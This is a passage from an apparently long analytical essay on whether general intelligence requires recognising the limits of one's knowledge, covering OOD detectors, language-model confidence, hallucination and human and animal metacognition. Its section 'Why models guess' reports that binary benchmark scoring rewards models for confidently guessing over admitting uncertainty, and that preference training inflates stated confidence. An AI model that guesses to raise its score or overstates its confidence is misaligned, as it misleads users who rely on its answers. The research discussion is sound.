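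Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind, but acknowledge that their results do not explain that success. Their theory considers the worst case each assumption permits, while benchmarks use particular datasets that were not chosen to defeat a particular detector.

Whether a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures can also depend on how the network represents them. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks evidently did not separate them, since its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. A network that had also learned to tell dogs from cats would probably have kept those features apart.

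### What a requirement could reasonably demand

These theorems limit what "general intelligence requires OOD recognition" can mean. They apply to any learner, biological or artificial, that has only familiar examples to learn from, so no person or machine could recognise every possible kind of unfamiliar input. General intelligence can at most require recognition under some assumption about what novelty looks like, for example that new things differ noticeably from old ones in shape, behaviour or purpose. The assumption could come from a system's design or from wide experience, and in people it could also come from evolution.

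Defenders of the definitional claim therefore have to say which kinds of novelty a generally intelligent system must recognise, and why it must recognise those. The attainment claim needs a similar restriction, because it is plausible only for kinds of novelty that occur in the world and interfere with learning or acting when a system misses them. A gap one millionth wide in a range of numbers would rarely meet either condition.

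The impossibility results do not show that the restricted ability is unnecessary, or that machines can't have it. The classifier experiments provide some evidence about the attainment claim. The network that could barely tell dogs from its known classes still labelled 95% of its aeroplanes, cats and trucks correctly, so competence at a narrow task does not require the ability or reliably produce it. General competence could be different, because a system that deals with dogs, cats and aeroplanes for many purposes may have to learn distinctions that a three-way classifier can ignore.

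## Do language models know what they do not know?

A language model's ability to answer a question often doesn't match how familiar the question is. Questions about people's birthdays are common on the web, but a model's training data may contain a person's name many times without ever giving the date. A model has almost certainly never been trained on one particular sum of two seven-digit numbers, but it may still add them correctly. A detector that scored how unusual the text was might therefore accept the birthday question and flag the sum, which would make it of little use to someone who wants correct answers.

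Researchers who study question answering mostly test whether the model has the answer, rather than whether the input resembles its training data. This is closer to error detection than to OOD detection. The two kinds of detection still overlap, because gaps in the training data are a common reason for a model to lack an answer. When a model lacks the answer but gives a plausible false one, researchers call it a hallucination.

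### Where to look for a model's confidence

An image classifier computes a confidence score when it chooses a label, but a language model writes text, and researchers have tried to measure its confidence in at least four ways.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. This works well when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. With free-form answers, it has the same weakness as perplexity on summaries, because a low probability may only mean that the answer has many acceptable wordings.

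Asking a model the same question several times can expose some of its errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The disagreement between the answers was enough to show that they were unreliable. But a model can also repeat its mistakes. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the same model always answered 2 or 3, although the word has only one.

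Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of several hundred papers, describes a test in which leading models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. More than 75% of the ratings fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. Researchers can also use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right.

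These methods can give quite different pictures of the same ability. One way to compare them comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human confidence. Here d′ measures how well a system separates right options from wrong ones when it answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would explain how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, if the confidence used all the evidence behind the answers. The ratio

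M = meta-d′ / d′

is 1 when the confidence uses all that evidence and lower when some of it is lost. A system with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4 has an M of 0.7. An AUROC for error detection mixes the two quantities, since a system with better evidence tends to get a better AUROC even if it uses that evidence badly. In one study that the survey covers, AUROC and M put the models in exactly opposite orders.

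The survey by Liu and colleagues gives M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence taken from token probabilities, and about 0.62 to 0.92 for confidence stated in words. The comparison is rough because the first range comes from small open models and the second mostly from larger ones on other tasks. Still, it suggests that a model's token probabilities can contain information about its errors that its stated confidence lacks.

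### Training a model to predict what it can answer

Much current work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, which are small and weak by today's standards. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples.

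When one of the given options is always right, though, a model only has to judge which is best. Kadavath and colleagues therefore replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse, because even the largest model avoided that option, and twenty worked examples did not fix the problem. Unlike the cat-and-dog classifier, these models could choose the equivalent of "neither", but they rarely did.

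Language models did better when asked about one answer at a time. The model first answers a question, then is shown its answer and judges whether it is true. P(True) is the probability it assigns to "true". Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved its judgements. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

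However, self-checking has an inherent difficulty. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. A plausible reason is that a model checks its own answers with the same knowledge it used to produce them, so it tends to judge its mistakes correct.

P(True) applies to a particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also studied whether a model can tell, before trying to answer a question, that it can't. They trained the model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then tested the model on new questions, including some from tasks not used in this training. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the largest model usually answered correctly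 from those it did not.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on every task except school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia taught the model something about its ability at arithmetic, but not much about its other abilities. It gave low scores to almost all the passages, including ones it could complete. The monitor therefore has its own OOD problem. It is a learned function and becomes less reliable on tasks unlike those it was trained on, which is where a user would need it most. Only the school maths problems were new to both the trivia-trained version and the more widely trained one. On those problems, the wider training raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 but changed the model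 from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

A high P(IK) might also reflect how easy a question is for anyone rather than what this model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two using two models of roughly equal ability but different training data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. The difference was small, but general difficulty can't explain it. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer or useful hints for a maths problem, although the training had included neither. One would expect this if P(IK) tracked what the model could currently answer.

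### How a familiar name leads to an invented fact

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that determines whether some models answer or decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, the tool that Shaheen and Mendelson used to detect off-topic texts. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the models for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

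They then looked for internal features that were active on one group and silent on the other. For each feature they computed

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

and, for features that mark known names, the same difference with the sign reversed. To find general features, they computed s separately for players, films, cities and songs, and picked the feature whose lowest score of the four was highest. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones in every category scores 0.8, while one that works perfectly for players and not at all for songs scores 0.

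The best features worked across all four categories. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These features resemble an OOD detector for names, although nobody trained the models to have one.

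To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's internal activity. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity, so they added a multiple of the direction and let the model continue. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, many of which it would otherwise have answered, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer a question about.

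The interventions were strong, about twice the size of the normal activity, and had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1. The refusals that Ferrando and colleagues counted were also standard phrases, such as "I don't have access to real-time information", which string matching can find. Even so, the results show that the feature helps cause refusals. It also reduces attention to the name in the later parts of the network that normally retrieve the facts. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had only learned to continue text, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Later training had apparently connected an existing signal to refusal.

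Anthropic's researchers reported a similar arrangement in one of their own models in 2025. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) explains that a circuit producing "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal for familiar names switched it off. The model therefore declined when the name was unfamiliar. The arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When the researchers asked for a paper by a well-known scientist, the model named a famous paper that someone else had written. Recognising the scientist had apparently switched off the refusal, although the model could not name one of the scientist's papers.

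This resembles the familiarity trap in image classifiers, where a new class that shares many features with a known one goes undetected. Familiarity with a name is a useful clue, since a model usually knows more about names it has encountered often. But knowledge is specific to the question. Someone can know what a scientist is famous for without knowing when they were born, and a signal based on the name alone can't show which of those questions a model can answer.

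Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal about the question as a whole. Among questions that a small chat model answered instead of declining, one feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732. So in many cases where the model invented an answer, its internal activity was already unusual before it wrote the first word. On ordinary web text, the same feature responded to sentences such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It seems to represent missing information in general, whether the model lacks it or people described in the text do.

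### Why models guess

These mechanisms explain how a model invents an answer, but not why training leaves it prone to inventing answers. Kalai and colleagues explain this in two stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text.

A collection could contain only true statements and still omit one person's birthday. A model trained on it learns that sentences about birthdays contain dates, so the best it can do is spread its probability over the 365 possible dates. Those probabilities are well calibrated, because each date has roughly a 0.3% chance of being right. But to finish a sentence about that person's birthday, the model has to pick one date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the sentence won't show how uncertain the date is.

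Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by using the language model as a judge of truth. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its test is an even mix of statements from the training source and random errors, and err_judge is its share of mistakes. The share of errors in what the model writes is then

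err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is small after ordinary pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is about 1/364. If the judge gets 10% of its cases wrong and δ is zero, at least 19.7% of the birthdays the model produces must be false. Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so whatever makes them hard to recognise also causes invention.

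The theorem also roughly predicts how often a model will invent facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When many facts appear only once, many similar facts probably don't appear at all.

A model could still avoid all such errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then imitate its training text very poorly. The bound applies to models straight after pretraining, and developers then train them further to be useful assistants, partly to reduce these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to the tests developers use to measure progress.

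Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most cited, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and none of them gives credit for expressing uncertainty. Under this scoring, guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. Naru News simulated 10,000 birthday questions with two programs that both knew 3,000 of the answers. One guessed the rest, getting 23 right and 6,977 wrong, and scored 3,023. The other answered "I don't know" to the rest and scored 3,000. Developers who choose the higher-scoring model would choose the one that guessed.

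Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the established tests, since a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh them. The instructions would name a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

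which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. Today's scoring is the case t = 0, in which any chance of being right is worth taking. In the birthday simulation, a threshold of 0.75 would leave the honest program on 3,000 points and put the guesser on −17,908.

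The rule only helps a model that can estimate p at least roughly. A model that is 90% confident in everything would still answer every question and be penalised for its mistakes. Penalties can also favour excessive caution, because a model that never answers scores 0.

Figures that OpenAI published in 2025, as reported by Naru News, show both effects. They cover two OpenAI models that answered short factual questions without searching the web.

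| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The guessing model scores higher if only right answers count. With t = 0.75, the cautious model would score −56 points per 100 questions and the guessing model −201, so both would score lower than a program that always printed "I don't know". The cautious model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered.

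But the figures also suggest that the model chose well which questions to decline. Assuming it knew about as much as the guesser, declining 52% of the questions at random would have cut its share of right answers from 24% to about 12%. Its actual share was 22%, so under the same assumption it lost about 2 right answers per 100 questions by declining and avoided about 49 wrong ones. A model can't do this just by sounding modest, because it has to pick out the questions it would probably get wrong.

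These results also affect how to read hallucination rates. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model with perfect knowledge of its own limits would still answer every question. A high hallucination rate can therefore come from poor monitoring, or from good monitoring that training did not reward the model for using. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays fit either explanation. Its answers varied, as one would expect if its probabilities were spread across many dates, and it answered despite an instruction to respond only if it knew.

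The scoring argument is weaker on how much each cause contributes, and tests may not be the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, because people may prefer confident ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way was badly overconfident, but that dividing all its logits by 2.5 before the softmax mostly repaired its calibration on three tests. With two options whose logits differ by 5, this lowers the top probability from 99.3% to 88%. The division keeps the options in the same order, so the training had evidently exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it.

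### Questions that have no answer

A model may be unable to answer a question because the fact is obscure, or because the question rests on a false premise, leaves out something essential, or concerns an event that hasn't happened yet. In 2025, Polina Kirichenko, Mark Ibrahim and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test whether models decline such questions. It combines 20 datasets covering unknown answers, missing information, false premises, subjective matters and outdated information. They tested 20 of the leading models of the time.

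Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Developers train reasoning models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. More surprisingly, this training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it concentrates on. A carefully written instruction improved abstention but did not solve the problem.

A possible reason follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Developers usually train reasoning on problems with known solutions and reward the model for reaching them. Giving up earns no reward, so the model learns to keep going. When a maths problem lacks a necessary number, the model may then supply one itself. This explanation is plausible but has not been demonstrated. If it is correct, reasoning training changes what counts as a normal question for the model and makes an impossible one harder for it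 to detect.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In Liu and colleagues' survey, one study limited to digit-manipulation tasks found that long chains of reasoning raised accuracy but made a model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. Another found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, could not keep track of how long its own reasoning was. The survey also lists MetaMedQA, a medical test that includes malformed questions and questions about fictional concepts, among the tests in which models failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge. A question about a made-up disease is a very clear case of a novel input, because no training text could have described the disease.

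Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and later models may do better. But the results show that models can get better at solving problems without getting better at abstaining, and that a method that improves one ability can damage the other.

### Treating invention as an OOD problem

Some of the tools from image classification still apply to language models, because a language model's final layer works like a classifier with one class per token. An image classifier that labels an aeroplane a dog is also, in a sense, hallucinating. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses this similarity to adapt two OOD detectors to detect wrong answers. The method needs no further training and only one answer from the model, whereas methods based on agreement between answers need several.

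The more successful detector measures how far the model's internal state is from a point where it would choose a different token. If z is the state just before the final layer, ĉ the chosen token and c an alternative, the distance is approximately

D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)·z + b_ĉ − b_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

where w and b are the final layer's weights and constants for each token. The top of the fraction is the gap between the two logits, and the bottom shows how quickly the gap closes as z moves. If the gap is 2 and the bottom is 4, the state only has to move 0.5 units before the other token wins. If the bottom is 1, it has to move 2 units, although the logits, and so the odds between the two tokens, are the same in both cases. The detector divides these distances by the distance of z from the average training state, averages them over the alternatives and then over every token of the answer, and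 flags answers with a low result.

The average training state is hard to obtain for a language model because the training data are usually secret and too vast and varied to sample fairly. Liu and colleagues instead use the state in which the model is least certain which token to choose, and calculate it from the final layer's weights. For their other detector, this worked better than an average taken from the test's training questions, with an AUROC of 66.1% against 62.8%.

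On commonsense questions with a small Llama model, the distance detector had an AUROC of 69.2% when it used the 1,000 most likely alternatives at each step, and 68.2% when it used the whole vocabulary, which includes many implausible tokens. Perplexity scored 63.2%. The distance detector is an improvement over perplexity, but any of these detectors would miss many wrong answers or raise many false alarms.

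Liu and colleagues define a hallucination as any incorrect answer, so they measure error detection rather than recognition of unfamiliar inputs. Commonsense questions are mostly about everyday things, and a model can get one wrong even when it contains nothing new. Their detector measures how close the model came to choosing a different word, and that kind of uncertainty can be low on entirely new inputs, as it can in image classifiers. The AUROC on commonsense questions therefore gives little idea of how the detector would respond to a question about a made-up disease.

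### Monitoring or a manner of speaking?

Models learn from text in which people often admit to not knowing things, and developers train them to decline some questions. A sceptic can therefore explain "I don't know" without assuming that the model monitors its own knowledge. On this view, the model has learned which questions people tend to answer that way, just as it has learned when to give other kinds of answer. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report both this view and its opposite, and conclude that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition.

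The sceptic's account explains much of what models say about themselves. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma 2 model whether it was sure it knew a player or song, it favoured "yes" even for names it knew nothing about. According to the survey, models often fail to lower their confidence after doing badly, and two models arguing opposite sides of a debate can both be highly confident of winning. The confidence levels that models state also cluster on three values, which looks more like a habit of speech than a measurement.

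But the account does not easily explain evidence that doesn't depend on models' reports about themselves. The signals for unknown names existed before anyone had trained the model to decline, and they were active more often for songs released too late to be in the training data. Two models of similar ability each predicted their own successes better than the other's. The survey describes games in which a model could do well only by using its knowledge of what it knew, without having to report it, and models showed some limited ability to do this. And if the cautious OpenAI model knew about as much as the guessing one, it could not have avoided so many errors while losing so few correct answers without some information about which answers it had.

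*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* goes further than the sceptic and holds that models have no mechanism for estimating what they don't know. That seems too strong given these results. More accurately, models have such signals but use them badly. The survey finds repeatedly that a model's internal activity predicts its errors but its behaviour takes little account of this, and that its expressed confidence doesn't match its measured confidence. Telling a model in its instructions that it has good metacognition brought the two closer together. That instruction can't give a model new information about its own knowledge, so some of the information must have been there already, unconnected to the confidence the model expressed.

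In the terms of psychology, language models have moderate monitoring and weak control. How far the monitoring extends matters more here than whether it is "real" in some deeper sense. A signal that tracks familiar names, or one trained on trivia to predict which trivia questions are hard, could be genuine self-knowledge and still fail on a new kind of question. The weak transfer from trivia to other tasks in 2022 was an early sign of this, and a later study in the survey found that how well models use their evidence still varies from one subject to another.

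This evidence on the attainment claim is mixed. Language models became competent at a very wide range of tasks while their knowledge of their own limits stayed patchy, so that competence evidently did not require a high degree of this ability. But the models do have some of it. Even a model as small as Gemma 2 developed some during pretraining, although the training did not target it. Learning a great many facts may also give a model some information about which facts it lacks. If so, a system with broad knowledge and no such information might be hard to build, even if nothing rules it out in principle.

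## How well do people recognise the limits of their knowledge?

People are the agreed example of general intelligence, so general intelligence can't require anything that people can't do. The definitional and attainment claims therefore can't require a machine to recognise the limits of its knowledge better than people do. The safety claim can set a higher standard, because someone may reasonably want a power station's control system to be more reliable than a person.

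The most basic form of the ability is a reflex. When something unexpected happens, such as a sudden noise, people and other animals turn towards it. The physiologist Evgeny Sokolov studied this orienting response in the 1950s. If the same noise repeats, the response weakens, which psychologists call habituation. The nervous system must therefore keep some record of past stimuli and compare new ones with it, much as an OOD detector does. But the reflex responds to unfamiliar stimuli, not to gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing an old friend's blood type.

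### The feeling of knowing

People can often tell whether an answer they can't recall is somewhere in their memory. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, which *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes as predicting that one will recognise an answer one can't recall. For example, *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that people with a word on the tip of their tongue can reject wrong words, guess the first letter and correctly predict that they would know the word on sight.

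The feeling is useful only if it is selective. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had failed to recall answers to general-knowledge questions tried to pick each one from four options. They were right 33.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so most of the answers they had failed to recall were not in their memory.

The feeling also affects how people search their memory, so it plays a role in control as well as monitoring. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a study that first measured how well participants remembered each item. Participants later searched longer before giving up on items they were more likely to recall, and searched for those items first when they had a choice.

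According to the psychologist Asher Koriat, people infer the feeling of knowing from whatever clues are accessible, rather than reading it directly from memory (summarised in Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*). One such clue is how familiar the question seems. This can mislead people, much as a scientist's familiar name switched off the "I don't know" response in Anthropic's model.

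Xia and colleagues looked for something like the tip-of-the-tongue state in six open language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families by giving them definitions and asking for the words. When a model had failed 21 times on a word, they tested whether it could pick the word from four options, and separately gave it the first letter. One model answered "isolationism" every time when the right word was "unilateralism", but produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts when given the letter "u". Across the English words the models had failed to produce, giving the right first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with trying again.

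When the models could not name a word, their reports about themselves did not show whether they would recognise it. Signals computed from the models distinguished words they could name from words they couldn't, but did not reliably separate the missing words they would recognise from those they wouldn't. A person with a word on the tip of their tongue has information about that difference, which these models either lacked or could not express. The models are small or old by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

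### Sensitivity and overall confidence

Psychologists call error detection metacognitive sensitivity and measure it separately from calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) shows how much the two can differ, using the example of a participant who is 100% sure of every right answer and 99% sure of every wrong one. This participant has perfect sensitivity, with an AUROC of 1, but is hugely overconfident.

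The review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) finds some evidence that training improves people's calibration, but none that it improves their sensitivity. This suggests that people learn to adjust their overall confidence more easily than they learn which answers to doubt.

On ordinary questions, people can be well calibrated on average. Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, asked 87 Japanese speakers 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan. When given two options, participants got 73% right and were 72% confident on average. Without options, their accuracy fell to 52% and their average confidence to 56%.

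### Overconfidence and the illusion of understanding

People are worse at judging their own accuracy when they lack the relevant knowledge. For *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote questions about an unnamed American university, such as whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. The data were not online, so nobody could look up the answers. After three practice questions, 110 people predicted how many of the next 30 they would get right. On average they predicted 18.0 and got 15.5, where random guessing would give 15. After answering, they still estimated 16.7 on average.

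Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This is weak evidence about their monitoring, because if nearly all the answers are guesses, the right ones are just lucky, and nothing in a person's mind distinguishes them from the rest. Their overconfidence is better evidence, because they had almost no relevant knowledge and on average didn't fully realise it.

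Cash and colleagues got the opposite result when they gave 22 difficult trivia questions to another 110 people. On average, participants answered 11.5 correctly but afterwards estimated that they had got 9.7 right, fewer than the 11 expected from guessing. People can evidently overestimate or underestimate how much they know.

Overconfidence usually grows with difficulty, and people are often underconfident on easy tests. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, favour a simple explanation of this "hard-easy effect": confidence changes with accuracy, but too little. Suppose accuracy is 90% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, while confidence falls only from 80% to 65%. People would then be 10 points underconfident on the easy test and 15 points overconfident on the hard one. Some apparent overconfidence may also be sensible. Steyvers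 and Peters point out that the best level of confidence to report can depend on the rewards for being right and the penalties for being wrong.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people also overestimate how well they understand things like bicycles and zips, and become much less confident when they have to explain in detail how these things work. Recognising a bicycle and knowing how to ride one apparently feel much like understanding its mechanism. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which summarises this "illusion of explanatory depth", also describes a version involving AI, in which users who had read explanations of a system's behaviour felt that they understood it but were poor at predicting what it would do in new cases. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, though, people could discover the limits of their understanding by trying to explain, even if they had not recognised them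 in advance.

### People and language models on the same questions

Cash and colleagues compared people with chatbots in five studies. In the third, 164 people and two chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. They predicted their scores beforehand and estimated them afterwards. Each chatbot did the task 30 times.

| | Sketches guessed correctly | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
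|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People estimated their performance more accurately after doing the task, while both chatbots became more overconfident. Gemini got nearly every answer wrong but afterwards estimated that it had done well. For individual sketches, the AUROC was similar, at 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, so the large difference was in calibration. Gemini's AUROC is uncertain because it gave so few right answers.

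Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on the experience of doing a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots can't. Their other results don't fully support this. On the trivia questions, two Claude models improved their estimates after answering, but people did not. On the university questions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was off by 1.1 questions on average when predicting its score, while people were off by 4.8. But scores vary less across 100 runs of one program than across 110 different people, which makes the program's scores easier to predict. Steyvers and Peters note that Cash and colleagues did not correct their AUROCs for differences in accuracy.

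Yoshizawa and colleagues found a clearer human advantage. GPT-4 answered more of the questions about Japan correctly than people did, but its average confidence stayed between 93% and 97% in every format while its accuracy ranged from 78% to 88%. This shows that a model can know more than people and still be worse at judging its answers, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the result may not hold for current models.

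Some newer models adjust better to difficulty. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to guess people's age at death and state the chance that each guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence adjusts fully and 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. Chat models averaged 0.73 and reasoning models 0.17. When the guess had to be within a year, the 11 models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was about 10%.

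More recently, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared one volunteer with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, on 200 multiple-choice questions about topics such as spatial reasoning and mathematics. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The volunteer answered all 200, with internet access and a minute for each. The volunteer's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.105. The two best models scored 0.103, and five of the 15 did worse than the 0.1875 expected from someone who guesses every answer and reports that they are guessing.

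The Brier score rewards correct answers as well as well-judged confidence, so the near-tie doesn't mean that the volunteer and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged their confidence equally well. The volunteer got 70.5% of the answers right and Gemini 82.7%. If each had stated that percentage as their confidence in every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208 and Gemini 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. By varying their confidence, the volunteer cut the score by half and Gemini by just over a quarter. The volunteer therefore seems to have had a better idea of which answers to trust, although the unknowable questions probably made that easier. One person is too small a sample to represent people in general.

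Later studies cover newer models but have no human participants. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol was about 98% confident but 82% right, while Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the questions. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 points, and the largest gap was almost 60 points. Some models may now be about as well calibrated as people on questions of this kind, but others clearly are not.

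### Monkeys that decline hard tests

Animals can't report their confidence in words, so psychologists let them decline a test. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, had them pick it out from others. On some trials they could skip the test and take a less attractive food. They remembered less after long delays and skipped more of those tests, but did well on the tests they chose to take. In another experiment, monkeys tried to pick out a picture they had seen earlier and then bet on their answer. One icon brought a large reward if they were right and nothing if they were wrong, while the other always brought a small reward. They chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

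Critics suggest that animals may behave this way without monitoring their memory. A monkey could learn to skip tests after long delays because they rarely earn a reward, just as it might learn to avoid a particular colour. But a review, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, reports that monkeys also tended to decline the test when they had been given no picture to remember. A rule about long delays would not explain that, and it would not easily explain the bets, which depended on whether the monkey had just answered correctly.

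*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* tested the learning explanation by varying how hard it was for monkeys to look for a reward before choosing. If looking were only a learned habit, making it harder should have had no effect, or the same effect whether or not the monkeys already knew where the reward was. Of nine monkeys that seemed to monitor their knowledge, five looked less when looking was harder and they knew the location, but kept looking when they didn't know it. The difference was statistically significant in only three, and individuals varied a lot.

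*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* also discusses the possibility that an animal might notice its own hesitation and treat it as a sign of difficulty, which it may have to learn to do. This would be a simple kind of monitoring, but it may still be genuine, since on Koriat's account people also infer what they know from clues. Hesitation comes from the animal's own processing, while the length of a delay is visible to anyone. The evidence favours at least some monitoring in monkeys, although it doesn't show that they think about their own thoughts.

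If monkeys do monitor their uncertainty, that ability is not enough for human-level generality, because monkeys can't do most of what people can. TRUECAM is evidence for the same conclusion in machines, because it is good at detecting unfamiliar tissue slides but can do nothing outside its narrow medical task.

### The argument from human imperfection

People often misjudge what they know, so general intelligence doesn't require perfect recognition of the limits of one's knowledge, but some recognition may still be necessary. Similarly, people's memories are unreliable, but this doesn't show that a mind with no memory could be generally intelligent.

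These experiments don't show that general intelligence is possible without any of this ability, because they didn't find a generally intelligent person who lacked it. People's confidence was informative about the sketches and fell when the questions about Japan got harder. It was almost uninformative mainly when they were guessing and had little knowledge to monitor.

Children are a harder case for the attainment claim. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* notes that they show few metacognitive abilities until late preschool age. By then they have learned to talk and much else, so much human learning seems possible without the ability to judge one's own knowledge explicitly. But infants already respond to new sights and sounds, so this doesn't show that they could learn as much without recognising novelty at all.

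Even if all healthy adults have some ability to recognise what they don't know, it doesn't follow that general intelligence requires it. All healthy adults also need sleep, but that doesn't show that a generally intelligent machine must sleep. A defender of the attainment claim needs to show what the ability contributes to learning or acting, and why nothing else could contribute it. A defender of the definitional claim can set the standard at human performance, as some definitions of AGI do, but then has to say which human performance counts. A test of stated confidence would be a fairly low bar, since a few models already match the one person who took ConfidenceBench. A better standard may be noticing, while explaining how something like a bicycle works, that one doesn't understand it, but these comparisons barely test that ability.

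## Do definitions of general intelligence require it?

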